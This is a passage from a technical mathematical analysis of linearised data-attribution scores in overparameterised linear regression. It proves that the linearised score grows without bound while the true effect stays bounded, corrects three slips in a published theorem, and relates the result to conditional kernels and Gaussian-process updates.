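After 1,000 steps, the leading term for A is 100 and S_lin is about 104, but the validation loss at the interpolating solution is only 0.5. The exact score S compares the losses of two real runs. Since no loss is negative, S cannot exceed the base run's average loss, which is about 0.51 over 1,000 steps. A's linearised score already exceeds the base run's average loss at the second step, when the two values are 3.40 and 2.61.

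So the theorem describes how the approximation behaves in the long run, while the true effect stays bounded. The approximation grows because it leaves out the candidate's own curvature. In the base run, A's residual settles at 1, so the recursion keeps adding the same term at every step.

### Proof

The linearised score, divided by L, is

S_lin(L) / L = (η / (L² m_val)) Σ r_s(i) ⟨r_val,t, Ψ_val H^(t−1−s) ψ_i⟩, summed over 0 ≤ s < t ≤ L.

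The proof replaces everything in this sum that depends on s or t with its long-run value and shows that these replacements do not change the limit. The remaining step is to count the terms.

Recall that H^nψ_i is the sum of Pψ_i and a part in the span of the base feature vectors. This second part decays at the same rates as the base residuals. Let q be the largest value of |1 − ηγ| over the eigenvalues γ of G. The step-size condition makes q less than 1, and the second part has length at most qⁿ‖ψ_i‖. In the example, q is 0.924.

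The same fact appears in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021), which studies gradient descent with more features than examples and shows that powers of H converge to the projector onto the null space.

**Bounding the part that decays.** The residuals converge, so they stay bounded, and we can choose a constant B that is at least |r_s(i)| · ‖Ψ_valᵀr_val,t‖ · ‖ψ_i‖ for all s and t. The decaying part then contributes at most

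(ηB / (L² m_val)) Σ q^(t−1−s).

For a fixed s, the sum over t is a geometric series and cannot exceed 1/(1 − q). There are L values of s, so the total contribution is at most ηB / (m_val (1 − q) L), which tends to zero.

**Replacing the residuals by their limits.** The parameters converge to θ̂ at rate q^s, and the predictions converge to their limits at the same rate, so |r_s(i) − r(i)| is at most a constant times q^s. Each s occurs in at most L pairs, so replacing r_s(i) by r(i) changes the double sum by at most a constant times L/(1 − q). Dividing by L² leaves an error of order 1/L.

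Replacing r_val,t by r_val introduces an even smaller error. Step t occurs in exactly t pairs, and the sum of t·q^t over all t is finite, so the replacement changes the double sum by a bounded amount and S_lin(L)/L by an amount of order 1/L². The error is smaller because a large validation residual early in training multiplies only the few pushes made by then, whereas a large early candidate residual leaves a displacement that contributes at every later step.

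**Counting the pairs.** Every remaining term is the same number, r(i)⟨r_val, Ψ_val P ψ_i⟩. A push at step 0 has L later steps at which we measure the loss, a push at step 1 has L − 1, and so on down to one, for a total of L(L + 1)/2 pairs. Dividing by L² gives

L(L + 1) / (2L²) = 1/2 + 1/(2L),

which tends to one half. This completes the proof.

Jain and colleagues give the argument for the score based on training on validation data, and state that the argument for S_lin is essentially the same. They also replace the residuals by their limits without giving a convergence rate. The residuals converge geometrically, so the total error is of order 1/L.

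### How long is the long run?

The order 1/L is not just an upper bound. For candidate A,

S_lin(L) = 0.1L + 4.1 + (about 3)/L

once the transients have gone. The constant 4.1 has three sources. The count of pairs supplies 0.1. A's residuals early in training are larger than their final value by a total of 15 over the whole run, and each unit of this excess permanently adds 0.2 to the third coordinate of the displacement, which makes 3. The remaining 1 comes from the part of A's pushes that lies in the span of the base features, where new pushes balance the fading of old ones.

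The constant term is larger than the growing term until step 41. S_lin/L for A is still 41% above its limit after 100 steps and 4% above it after 1,000.

For D, S_lin has a constant term but no growing term, and it settles at 3. A limit of zero in the theorem therefore means that the score stops growing, though it can still be substantial. If two candidates both have a limit of zero, we cannot use the theorem to rank them, and their ranking depends on the constant terms.

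The number of steps before the theorem describes the score depends mainly on 1/(1 − q), which is about 13 in the example. With a stable step size, 1 − q is at most twice the ratio of the smallest eigenvalue of G to the largest. In the random-feature setting of Xu and colleagues, this ratio is inversely proportional to the size of the base set, so the number of steps grows at least in proportion to that size.

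### Three slips in the printed theorem

The formula has the same three errors in the October 2025 preprint by Jain and colleagues and in the version published at ICLR 2026. The errors don't affect the idea of the proof, but they matter to anyone who puts numbers into the formula.

The first is the inverted step-size condition, η < ‖Ψ‖²/2, which should be η < 2/‖Ψ‖². We can catch this by checking units. The product ηΨᵀΨ maps a parameter vector to another parameter vector, so η has units of one over a squared feature, but the printed condition compares it with a squared feature. Multiplying every feature by ten would lower the true limit on the step size by a factor of 100 but raise the printed limit by the same factor.

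*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* states the condition correctly, not inverted, in a lemma that calls it necessary and sufficient. Strictly, it is not necessary, because an unstable run can also converge if its first residual vector has no component along the unstable directions. The printed condition allows η = 1 in the small example, but q is then above 1 and S_lin/L has no finite limit.

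The second slip is a misplaced transpose. The printed theorem has ⟨r_val, Ψ_valᵀ P ψ_i⟩, with Ψ_val defined as the matrix whose rows are the validation feature vectors. Ψ_val is therefore m_val × p, so it can multiply the p-entry vector Pψ_i, and the result has one entry per validation point, as r_val does. Its transpose is p × m_val and cannot multiply Pψ_i unless m_val = p. In the example, Ψ_val is the single row (1, 1, 1) and Pψ_i for A is (0, 0, 1), so Ψ_val P ψ_i is 1, but Ψ_valᵀ P ψ_i is undefined.

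The formula also lacks a factor 1/m_val. Jain and colleagues define the validation loss as a mean over the validation points, so its gradient includes this factor, and the limit should too. The error doesn't affect the small example, which has only one validation point. If we list that point twice, the mean loss stays the same at every step of both runs, so S and S_lin do not change and the limit for A must still be 0.1. But the printed inner product now adds two equal terms and gives 0.2.

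The factor is lost in the appendix. The proof writes the gradient of the validation loss with 1/m in place of 1/m_val and the base matrix Ψ in place of Ψ_val, then drops the 1/m in the next formula. Using Ψ literally would make the limit zero for every candidate, since ΨP = 0.

### What each factor measures

Written out over the validation points z_1, z_2, …, the limit is

(η / (2 m_val)) r(i) Σ r_val,j k̃(z_j, x_i), summed over j,

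where k̃(z, x) = ψ(z)ᵀPψ(x) is the conditional kernel, the similarity of two inputs after removing what the base set already determines.

The leading term of S_lin depends on the step size only through the product ηL, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves it unchanged. This makes ηL the natural measure of training time here.

The candidate's residual r(i), the error that the fully trained base model still makes on the candidate, sets the strength of each push late in training. If the base model predicts the candidate correctly, the pushes shrink to zero and the candidate's influence has no long-run growth, however unusual its features are.

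The residual at each validation point determines how much a small change in the prediction would affect the loss there, and which direction of change would reduce it. If the base model predicts a validation point exactly, the loss and its slope are both zero at that point, so a small change in the prediction has no first-order effect on the loss.

All these residuals depend on where training starts, because training from θ_0 ends at θ̂ + Pθ_0. P does not depend on θ_0. Starting from (0, 0, −1), the model ends with a validation residual of 2 and residuals of 2, 4, 4 and 3 on A, B, C and D, and the limits become 0.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. Starting from (0, 0, 1), the final model predicts the validation point exactly, so all four limits are zero, even though the model is still wrong by 2 on C. A different pretrained model can therefore change the scores, and even their order, with the same data and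 features.

### The conditional kernel

Substituting P = I − ΨᵀG⁻¹Ψ into the definition of k̃ gives

k̃(z, x) = k(z, x) − k(z)ᵀ G⁻¹ k(x).

Here k(z, x) = ψ(z)ᵀψ(x) is the ordinary kernel, and k(x) = Ψψ(x) is the vector of ordinary kernels between x and the m base examples. The inverse of the Gram matrix enters the answer here. Carrying a push forward through very many steps of training on the base set has the same effect as the subtraction, even though gradient descent never inverts a matrix.

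The vector G⁻¹k(x) holds the coefficients of the combination of base feature vectors that comes closest to ψ(x). For candidate A, k(x) is (0, 1) and the coefficients are (−1, 1), meaning the second base example minus the first. The validation point has k(z) = (1, 2), so the subtracted term is −1 + 2 = 1. The other three candidates have the same first two features as A, so they have the same k(x) and lose the same amount:

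| Candidate | Ordinary kernel with the validation point | Determined by the base set | Conditional kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The long-run value of the unpropagated score has the same form, but with the ordinary kernel and without the factor of one half. If we carry each push forward by K steps and let K grow, the conditional kernel replaces the ordinary kernel, and the values for the four candidates tend to 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. These values are growth rates per step, and they are twice the limits in the theorem because the averaging there halves them.

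### The same formula in Gaussian processes

The conditional kernel also appears in statistics, in the study of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. If we draw a linear model's parameters independently from a standard normal distribution, the model is a Gaussian process, and the covariance between its values at two inputs x and x′ is the ordinary kernel k(x, x′).

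Suppose we learn the function's values on the base set without noise. The function is still a Gaussian process. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a work on randomised algorithms for matrix computations, states as a theorem that the new mean is the kernel interpolant, which in the linear model is the prediction of θ̂, and that the new covariance is k̃ as given above, there called the residual kernel. Its diagonal entry k̃(x, x) is the variance that remains at x.

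In the small example, conditioning on the base set fixes the first two parameters at 1 and 2 and leaves the third, c, standard normal. The function's value is 3 + c at the validation point, 2 + c at A and C, 2 + 2c at B, and 2 at D. The covariance between the value at the validation point and the value at each of the other points is therefore 1 for A and C, 2 for B, and 0 for D, as in the table.

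We can therefore read k̃(z, x_i) as indicating whether learning the truth about the candidate would tell us anything about the validation point, given that we already know the base set. For D it would not, because D's prediction is already certain under this model. From its target of 5 we could learn only that the target or the model is wrong.

The geometry behind the formula is the one that P already suggested. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that the conditional covariance equals the inner product of two remainders, each of them what is left of an input's representation after its best approximation by the base inputs. It is therefore close to zero either when one of the remainders is short or when the two are nearly orthogonal. The remaining variance at x is the squared length of the remainder at x, and it shrinks as the base inputs surround x more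 densely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|k̃(z, x)| ≤ √(k̃(z, z) k̃(x, x)),

so a candidate can have a large limit only if the base set leaves uncertainty both at the candidate and at some validation point. Adding examples to the base set can only lower these variances.

*A Kernel-Based Approach for Modelling Gaussian Processes with Functional Information* (2022) obtains the same kernel using functions instead of probabilities, by projecting onto the functions that are zero wherever the process is already fixed. In the linear model, these functions are the changes to the predictions that do not affect any base prediction. Late in training, the surviving part of each push from the candidate is a multiple of Pψ_i. It changes the prediction at z by a multiple of k̃(z, x_i), which is zero when z is a base input.

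The correspondence is between formulas. Gradient descent from a fixed start produces one parameter vector, not a distribution, and the theorem does not assume the normal prior. But the correspondence lets us compute the conditional kernel with standard Gaussian-process software, subject to one numerical caution.

*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) notes that when the kernel matrix has no inverse, one can assume a very small amount of noise, known as jitter, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of G. This makes the inverse exist but slightly changes the kernel. With a jitter of 0.01, D's conditional kernel with the validation point is about 0.01 instead of 0, and D's limit becomes 0.003. The theorem doesn't need jitter if both P and θ̂ use the pseudoinverse of Ψ. The proof then uses only the nonzero eigenvalues, and the limit has the same form.

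### Zero, positive and negative limits

The limit is zero in any of the following cases:

- The base model predicts the candidate exactly, so r(i) = 0.
- The candidate's feature vector is a combination of base feature vectors, so Pψ_i = 0, as for D.
- The base model predicts every validation point exactly.
- The validation points that still have errors are unrelated to the candidate once we remove what the base set determines, or their contributions cancel.

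With a single validation point, the influence has the same sign as r(i) · r_val · k̃(z, x_i). If the kernel is positive, training on the candidate moves the predictions on the candidate and the validation point in the same direction, which helps if the model under-predicts both or over-predicts both.

Changing A shows the other cases. If A's target were 1 instead of 3, its residual would be −1 and its limit −0.1, because training on A would lower a validation prediction that is already too low. If we also changed A's features to (0, 1, −1), the limit would return to 0.1. Training on A would still lower the prediction on A, but it would do so by raising the third parameter, which raises the validation prediction.

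A candidate with a correct target can still have a negative limit. This cannot happen in the small example, but only because the base set leaves a single direction free there. Suppose instead that there are two free features, with true parameters 1 and 0, and that the candidate has the values 1 and 2 on them while the validation point has 1 and −2. The base model sets both free parameters to zero, so with accurate targets it under-predicts both points by 1. The conditional kernel between them is 1 − 4 = −3, and with η = 0.2 the limit is −0.3. Updates from the candidate change the two free parameters in proportion to its features, so most of the change goes to the second parameter, which was already correct, and this lowers the validation prediction.

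Such accidents average out over a large and varied validation set. Take the simplest case, in which the validation features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, and all targets are accurate except perhaps the candidate's. Let g be the error that the base model makes on the candidate's true value, and let ε be the error in the candidate's target, so that r(i) = g + ε. For a large validation set the limit is then approximately

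(η / 2) g (g + ε).

If the target is accurate, this equals (η/2) r(i)², which is never negative. Ranking candidates by long-run influence is then the same as ranking them by squared residual, so the best candidates are those the base model gets most wrong. If the target is inaccurate, the error ε can raise the score, lower it or change its sign.

C illustrates the danger in the small example, which has one validation point. It differs from A only in its inflated target, and its limit is three times as large. The formula is linear in the candidate's residual and has no term that separates a useful surprise from a wrong label, at least when both point in the same direction. Fitting C exactly would overshoot the validation target, but a first-order score does not account for overshoot.

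### When the growth appears and when it doesn't

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found the same growth in a different setting. They study the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to an example's weight (Δ_t in the notation used here) when stochastic gradient descent runs for a very long time on a general loss. To prove that the derivative converges, they have to assume that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions of the training loss, and they note that the derivative diverges otherwise.

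In the linear model, the flat directions are the null space of Ψ. An example from the base set always satisfies the assumption, because P maps its feature vector to zero. A candidate satisfies it in the long run only if r(i) or Pψ_i is zero. We should therefore expect linear growth for an example from outside the base set.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues let the step size shrink during training, which changes how fast the displacement grows. If step s has size η_s, the component of the displacement in the null space is Pψ_i times the sum of η_s r_s(i), so in the long run it grows in proportion to the accumulated step size. With a constant step size, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. With step sizes proportional to 1/s, it grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps, but still without bound.

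Damping, which adds a positive constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian, removes the growth altogether. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* adds it because the Hessian of a neural network can have negative curvature, which would make the simulated updates unstable. In a flat direction, T steps of undamped pushes add up to a factor of ηT, but with damping the factor is

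(1 − (1 − ηλ)^T) / λ,

which levels off at 1/λ. For η = 0.2 and λ = 0.01, it is 86.5 after 1,000 steps instead of 200, and it can never exceed 100. Every candidate then has a finite long-run score, but for a candidate like A the size of the score is mostly a consequence of the chosen λ.

How much the flat directions matter on real data has to be measured. On a regression task with concrete-strength data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the gradient of the output they measured had only a tiny component in the null space of the Hessian. This would make PΨ_valᵀr_val small, and with it the limit for every candidate. In the small example, by contrast, a third of the squared length of the validation feature vector lies in the null space. One regression task is weak evidence about settings where the base set is small and the model large. Even if the growth rate is small, the growing term eventually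 overtakes the rest of the linearised score.

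## What does adding the example do to the finished model?

For a candidate such as A, the linearised score grows without limit while the true effect stays bounded. To find the true effect, we compare the final models of the two runs. For most candidates, both are interpolating solutions, so we only need a formula for how θ̂ changes when the base set gains one example.

### The add-one update

Take a candidate whose feature vector ψ_i is not a combination of the base feature vectors, so that Pψ_i is not zero. Some parameter vector then fits the base set and the candidate exactly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest-norm vector that does so. The formula for it is the same as before, with m + 1 examples and an enlarged Gram matrix:

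G⁺ = [[G, k], [kᵀ, k(x_i, x_i)]].

Here k = Ψψ_i is the vector of ordinary kernels between the candidate and the base examples. To invert G⁺, we eliminate in blocks. Subtracting kᵀG⁻¹ times the top block row from the bottom row removes kᵀ and leaves a single number in the corner:

s = k(x_i, x_i) − kᵀG⁻¹k.

This number, the Schur complement of G in G⁺, is also the candidate's conditional kernel with itself. Write it k̃(i,i) for short. It equals ψ_iᵀPψ_i, the squared length of Pψ_i, so it is positive and we can finish the elimination:

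(G⁺)⁻¹ = [[G⁻¹ + G⁻¹kkᵀG⁻¹/s, −G⁻¹k/s], [−kᵀG⁻¹/s, 1/s]].

Multiplying this matrix by the targets (y, y_i) gives the coefficients with which the feature vectors combine into the new solution. The candidate's coefficient is (y_i − kᵀG⁻¹y)/s. Since kᵀG⁻¹y is the old model's prediction on the candidate, the coefficient is r(i)/s. The base coefficients change from G⁻¹y to G⁻¹y − (r(i)/s)G⁻¹k. Adding everything up,

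θ̂⁺ = θ̂ + (r(i)/s)(ψ_i − ΨᵀG⁻¹Ψψ_i) = θ̂ + r(i) Pψ_i / k̃(i,i).

This is an exact fit. The shift is a multiple of Pψ_i, so it doesn't change any base prediction, and it changes the prediction on the candidate by r(i) ψ_iᵀPψ_i / k̃(i,i), which equals r(i).

For candidate A, k = (0, 1), G⁻¹k = (−1, 1) and s = 2 − 1 = 1. The base coefficients change from (−1, 2) to (0, 1), and A's coefficient is 1. The new solution is (1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 1). The first base example now has a coefficient of zero, but the model still fits it.

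*Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (Bibas and Feder, 2021) uses the same update, taken from earlier work on recursive least squares, and shows that it increases the squared norm of the solution by r(i)²/k̃(i,i). In the small example, the squared norm grows from 5 to 6 with A or B, and to 14 with C. The paper studies how far to trust a prediction. If Pψ_i is short, fitting a target even slightly different from the model's prediction greatly increases the norm. Adding a candidate that the base set almost determines can therefore move the finished model very far.

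The corresponding formula for predictions is standard in geostatistics, where Gaussian-process interpolation goes by the name of kriging. Chevalier and Ginsbourger (2012), in *Corrected Kriging update formulae for batch-sequential data assimilation*, give a general version. With one new observation, the prediction at z changes by

r(i) k̃(z, x_i) / k̃(i,i),

the candidate's residual times a ratio of conditional kernels.

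### The change in validation loss

Let c = r(i)/k̃(i,i), and let b_j = k̃(z_j, x_i) be the conditional kernel between the candidate and validation point z_j. Adding the candidate raises the prediction at z_j by c b_j, so the residual there falls from r_val,j to r_val,j − c b_j. The loss is half the squared residual, and so

R_val(θ̂) − R_val(θ̂⁺) = (1/m_val) Σ [c r_val,j b_j − ½ c² b_j²], summed over j.

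The first term contains the same product of residuals and conditional kernels as the long-run limit of S_lin/L, and equals that limit multiplied by 2/(η k̃(i,i)). Both formulas therefore describe a move in the same direction along Pψ_i. The exact formula also gives the length of the move, and its second term penalises moving the validation predictions too far.

| Candidate | k̃(i,i) | Finished model | Change in validation prediction | Reduction in validation loss |
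|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 2, 1) | +1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | (1, 2, 1) | +1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | (1, 2, 3) | +3 | −1.5 |
| D | 0 | (0, 4, 0) | +1 | 0.5 |

A and B lead to the same model, which predicts the validation point perfectly. C takes the validation prediction from 3 to 6, past the target of 4, and quadruples the loss.

The formula doesn't apply to D, because D's feature vector lies in the span of the base features, so k̃(i,i) is zero. No parameter vector fits all three examples, so training converges to the least-squares solution (0, 4, 0), which is off by 1 on each of them. This model predicts 4 at the validation point, so D lowers the validation loss as much as A does. That is luck, because D's target is 3 too high and the errors it introduces in the first two parameters cancel an error in the third.

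### The exact score over a long run

In every run the losses converge, so the exact score S converges to the reduction in the table. Dividing by L once more then gives zero:

| Candidate | S after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | Limit of S | S_lin after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 104.10 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 408.41 |
| C | 0.35 | −1.10 | −1.46 | −1.5 | 306.32 |
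| D | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 3.00 |

So S/L tends to zero for every candidate, while S_lin/L tends to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 for A, B and C.

Adding C lowers the validation loss for the first four steps, when the model under-predicts almost everything and any increase in its predictions brings the validation prediction closer to its target. From the fifth step on, the run with C has a higher validation loss than the run without it. The exact score stays positive until step 15 because it is an average from the start of training. The linearised score of C never turns negative.

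### A candidate orthogonal to the base features

The simplest case where the approximation fails is a candidate that shares no features with the base set, so that Ψψ = 0 and Pψ = ψ. Training on either the candidate or the base set then never changes predictions on the other. From a zero start, the candidate's residual in the base run has the same value r at every step.

Give the candidate weight ε, and let a_t be the multiple of ψ that it has added to the parameters after t steps. The candidate's residual in its own run is r − a_t‖ψ‖², so

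a_{t+1} = a_t + ηε(r − a_t‖ψ‖²).

This recursion has the solution

a_t = (r/‖ψ‖²) (1 − (1 − ηε‖ψ‖²)^t).

If we fix the number of steps and let ε go to zero, a_t is approximately ηεrt. Its derivative with respect to ε is ηrt, which is the linear growth in the theorem. If we instead fix ε, however small, and let training continue for ever, a_t tends to r/‖ψ‖², and ε has disappeared from the answer. The two limits do not commute:

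- ε → 0 first, then t → ∞: the shift tends to 0.
- t → ∞ first, then ε → 0: the shift tends to rψ/‖ψ‖².

In an interpolating model, an example's weight ε affects only how fast training fits the example. Training eventually fits every example with a positive weight, so a weight of one millionth has the same effect on the finished model as full weight. The finished model therefore jumps as soon as ε rises above zero, and it has no derivative with respect to ε at zero.

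For example, the candidate with features (0, 0, 1) and target 1 has r = 1 and ‖ψ‖² = 1. The table shows the true value of the third parameter, with the linear prediction in brackets.

| Weight ε | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 (1) | 1.000 (10) | 1.000 (100) | 1.000 (1,000) |
| 0.1 | 0.096 (0.1) | 0.636 (1) | 1.000 (10) | 1.000 (100) |
| 0.01 | 0.010 (0.01) | 0.095 (0.1) | 0.632 (1) | 1.000 (10) |

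The linear prediction reaches the full shift at

t = 1/(ηε‖ψ‖²),

when the true shift is only about 63% of its final size. It is about 10% too high at a fifth of that time, and beyond t it is useless. At full weight and η = 0.2, this happens after just five steps.

Other candidates can take longer to fit because training on the base examples partly reverses the changes they make. Training on A changes the second and third parameters, and training on the base examples moves the second one back. The slowest component of the error in the run with A shrinks by about 4% per step, compared with 20% for the orthogonal candidate, so its timescale is 25 steps instead of 5. In both cases, the candidate stops changing the parameters once the model fits it.

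### Why the published error bound does not help

Jain and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/m² on the difference between S and S_lin. The bound holds at every length of training, but only if the base loss curves upwards in every direction. Specifically, their Proposition 1 requires the Hessian of the mean base loss to be at least c₀ times the identity, with c₀ positive.

In the proof, this assumption means that each step of base training shrinks a displacement to at most 1 − c₀ηm times its previous size. The candidate's pushes therefore form a convergent geometric series, so the displacement never exceeds a constant divided by m. The approximation leaves out the candidate's own curvature, which adds an error of order η/m at each step. These errors shrink by the same factor at every later step, so they also form a convergent series, with a total of order 1/m².

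In an overparameterised linear model, the loss has flat directions, so c₀ cannot be positive and nothing shrinks a displacement along Pψ_i. With a stable step size and bounded residuals, the displacement can grow in proportion to ηt, and the error from the missing curvature can grow in proportion to η²t².

With η of order 1/m, the error in the score after L steps is then at most of order L²/m², which agrees with the published rate when L is fixed. But a larger base set usually needs longer training. In the random-feature setting of Xu and colleagues, the number of steps to convergence grows at least in proportion to m, by which point the bound no longer guarantees a small error. So the linearised score can be accurate for a short fine-tuning run and badly wrong for a model trained to convergence on the same data.

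### Putting the candidate's own curvature back

The missing curvature is easy to restore. Let δ_t = θ_t⁺ − θ_t be the true difference between the two runs. At step t the candidate's residual in its own run is r_t(i) − ψ_iᵀδ_t, and subtracting one update from the other gives

δ_{t+1} = (I − ηΨᵀΨ − ηψ_iψ_iᵀ) δ_t + η r_t(i) ψ_i.

This recursion differs from the earlier one only in the term −ηψ_iψ_iᵀ, which replaces the Hessian of the base set with that of the base set plus the candidate. For squared loss, the recursion is exact, even when the residuals r_t(i) come from the base run. For A, the first displacement is still (0, 0.6, 0.6). The second is (−0.12, 0.72, 0.84), which raises the validation prediction by 1.44. This matches the real run exactly, whereas the earlier recursion gave 1.92.

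The recursion also ends at the add-one shift, r(i)Pψ_i/k̃(i,i). A fixed point δ satisfies (ΨᵀΨ + ψ_iψ_iᵀ)δ = r(i)ψ_i, and the shift does so because Ψ maps it to zero and its inner product with ψ_i is r(i). To recover the exact score S, we must also keep the quadratic term of the validation loss at each step.

Luo, Ren and Barber (2023), in *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*, use this kind of recursion to estimate how a model would have trained without each of its examples in turn. Their update uses the Hessian of the dataset on which the hypothetical run trains. Here that dataset includes the candidate, so the Hessian does too. Their error bound is proportional to how fast the Hessian can change as the parameters move, so it is zero for squared loss, whose Hessian is constant. They assume that the loss curves in every direction, but the recursion is exact for squared loss even without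 that assumption, because the approximate and exact recursions start from the same point and apply the same linear map.

Luo and colleagues ran simulations of logistic regression with 20 features, where the Hessian does change and their iterative method is therefore approximate. They compared the method with two standard one-step corrections, a Newton step and the infinitesimal jackknife (essentially a classical influence function). Early in training, both corrections were less accurate than making no correction, while the iterative method was much more accurate. Its final error fell from 0.0015 with 250 examples to 0.000068 with 1,000, roughly matching the predicted rate of one over the square of the sample size.

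With 1,000 examples, the method was six to seven times as fast as real retraining. This speed-up depends on having many more examples than features. Scoring all n examples takes on the order of np² operations per step, compared with n²p for retraining, so the advantage disappears when p exceeds n. In the linear model we can avoid the large matrices by applying ψ_iψ_iᵀ as an inner product, but then each candidate's recursion takes about as much computation as its second training run. SGD-influence can score all examples with one backward pass because it uses the same matrices to carry every displacement forward. Including the candidate's own curvature makes the matrix different for each candidate, so a shared pass no longer works.

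A formula in Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, shows in another way how the curvature keeps the effect finite. It concerns models with a ridge penalty λ, and for squared loss it reads

shift = (ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹ψ_i × (the candidate's residual after training on it).

As λ goes to zero, the inverse matrix grows without bound in the null space, and the residual after training shrinks to zero at the same rate. For A with λ = 0.01, the inverse multiplies the third feature by 100, the residual after training is about 0.01, and the third parameter moves by about 1. The linearised score uses the base model's residual, which stays at about 1 and so doesn't offset the growth of the inverse.

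### Ranking errors

The long-run limit is four times as large for B as for A, although adding either example leads to the same finished model. The base set fixes the first two parameters at 1 and 2. Fitting A exactly then requires the third parameter to be 1, and fitting B exactly requires twice the third parameter to be 2, which is the same condition. The limits differ by a factor of four because B's residual and its conditional kernel with the validation point are both twice as large as A's.

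Rescaling an example also changes the limit without changing the finished model. If we multiply a candidate's features and target by 10, any model that fits one version exactly also fits the other, so both give the same finished model. But the limit becomes 100 times as large. The exact update cancels this factor because it divides by k̃(i,i), which also grows by a factor of 100.

The higher value for B is partly informative, because B moves the third parameter faster. This gives B a small advantage when training is short. After 10 steps the exact scores are 1.20 for B and 1.09 for A, and by 1,000 steps the advantage is almost gone.

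*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) proves a related result for ordinary regression, where there are fewer features than examples. The classical influence function leaves out a divisor that differs between examples, so it can fail to identify the example whose removal would change a prediction most. In this setting too, estimates that correlate well with the true effects can be misleading about the most extreme examples, which are often the ones people want to find.

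### Sign errors

C has a limit of 0.3, three times A's, but makes the finished model worse. With one validation point, a candidate helps if it moves the validation prediction in the right direction by less than twice the residual. A candidate with the same features as A and C helps if its target is between 2 and 4, and helps most at 3, but its limit keeps rising with the target.

Errors of this kind go in only one direction. The first term of the exact change has the same sign as the limit, and the second term can only lower the result. So if a candidate outside the span of the base features has a negative limit, adding it certainly makes the finished model worse on the validation set. A positive limit guarantees nothing unless we also know the size of the move. (For a candidate in the span, like D, the limit is zero whether it helps or harms.)

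For a large and varied validation set with accurate targets, the exact change takes a simple form. As before, let g be the base model's error on the candidate's true value and ε the error in the candidate's target, and assume uncorrelated validation features with variance 1. If the base targets are accurate too, the average of r_val,j b_j is approximately g, the average of b_j² is approximately k̃(i,i), and the reduction in loss is

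(g² − ε²) / (2k̃(i,i)).

A candidate therefore helps if the error in its target is smaller than the base model's error on that candidate. In the small example, this formula happens to be exact for A, B and C. For C, g = 1 and ε = 2, which gives (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The long-run limit in the same setting is (η/2)g(g + ε), which is positive for any target error in the same direction as g, however large.

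The divisor k̃(i,i) can make a sign error very harmful. If D's third feature changes from 0 to 0.1 and its target stays at 5, its limit becomes 0.1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.03, the smallest positive value among the candidates. But D no longer lies in the span, so training will eventually fit it exactly, and the only way to raise its prediction by 3 without changing the fit to the other examples is to raise the third parameter by 30. The finished model is (1, 2, 30). It predicts 33 at the validation point, and the validation loss rises from 0.5 to 420.5. The damage builds up slowly, with a timescale of about 1,500 steps, so stopping early would avoid most of it, although the run with this candidate is already worse than the base run by step 50.

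### Adding several candidates

People who select data usually add many examples at once, often those with the highest individual scores. The limits for A and B add up to 0.5, but adding both leads to the same model as adding either one. After we add A, the model predicts B exactly, so B's residual is zero and adding B doesn't change the model.

Chevalier and Ginsbourger give the exact update for a group of new observations. It multiplies by the inverse of the matrix of conditional kernels between the new points, where the single-example update divides by k̃(i,i). The matrix's off-diagonal entries account for what the new points share. An earlier published variance formula omitted these entries, and in a simple example it gave a remaining variance of 3/8 instead of the correct 1/8.

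One practical remedy is to recompute the scores after each choice. When Hu and colleagues looked for the most influential groups to remove, they found that doing so captured interactions that a fixed ranking misses, including in tests on neural networks. It takes more computation than a fixed ranking.

Choosing training examples by a fixed ranking can work worse than choosing them at random. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), a small network trained from scratch on the examples with the highest first-order influence had a higher test loss than one trained on random examples. The tests used subsets of 500 to 5,000 examples from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. An earlier method did better than the first-order scores but worse than random selection at most subset sizes. The paper attributes the poor results to subsets that left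 out entire classes.

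## What changes when the example is already in the training set?

People who study a finished model often want to know which of its own training examples led to a prediction. Jain and colleagues define their scores only for examples outside the base set, so the question needs a separate treatment. We could give a base example slightly more weight, remove it and retrain, or add up all the updates it contributed during training. For an interpolating model these measures disagree, as the two base examples show. The model predicts 3 at the validation point, and the table splits or changes that prediction in each way:

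| Measure | Base example 1 | Base example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of extra weight | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction with the example minus prediction without it | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of the example's own updates | −1 | 4 |

### Extra weight has only a temporary effect

Give base example i the weight 1 + ε and leave the others at 1. The derivative of the parameters with respect to ε follows the same recursion as for a candidate,

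Δ_{t+1} = HΔ_t + η r_t(i) ψ_i,

but the residual r_t(i) now belongs to an example that training is fitting, so it goes to zero. The feature vector ψ_i is also a row of Ψ. Write u_i for the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that ψ_i = Ψᵀu_i. Then

Δ_t = ηΨᵀ Σ (I − ηG)^(t−1−s) u_i [(I − ηG)^s y]_i, summed over s = 0, …, t − 1.

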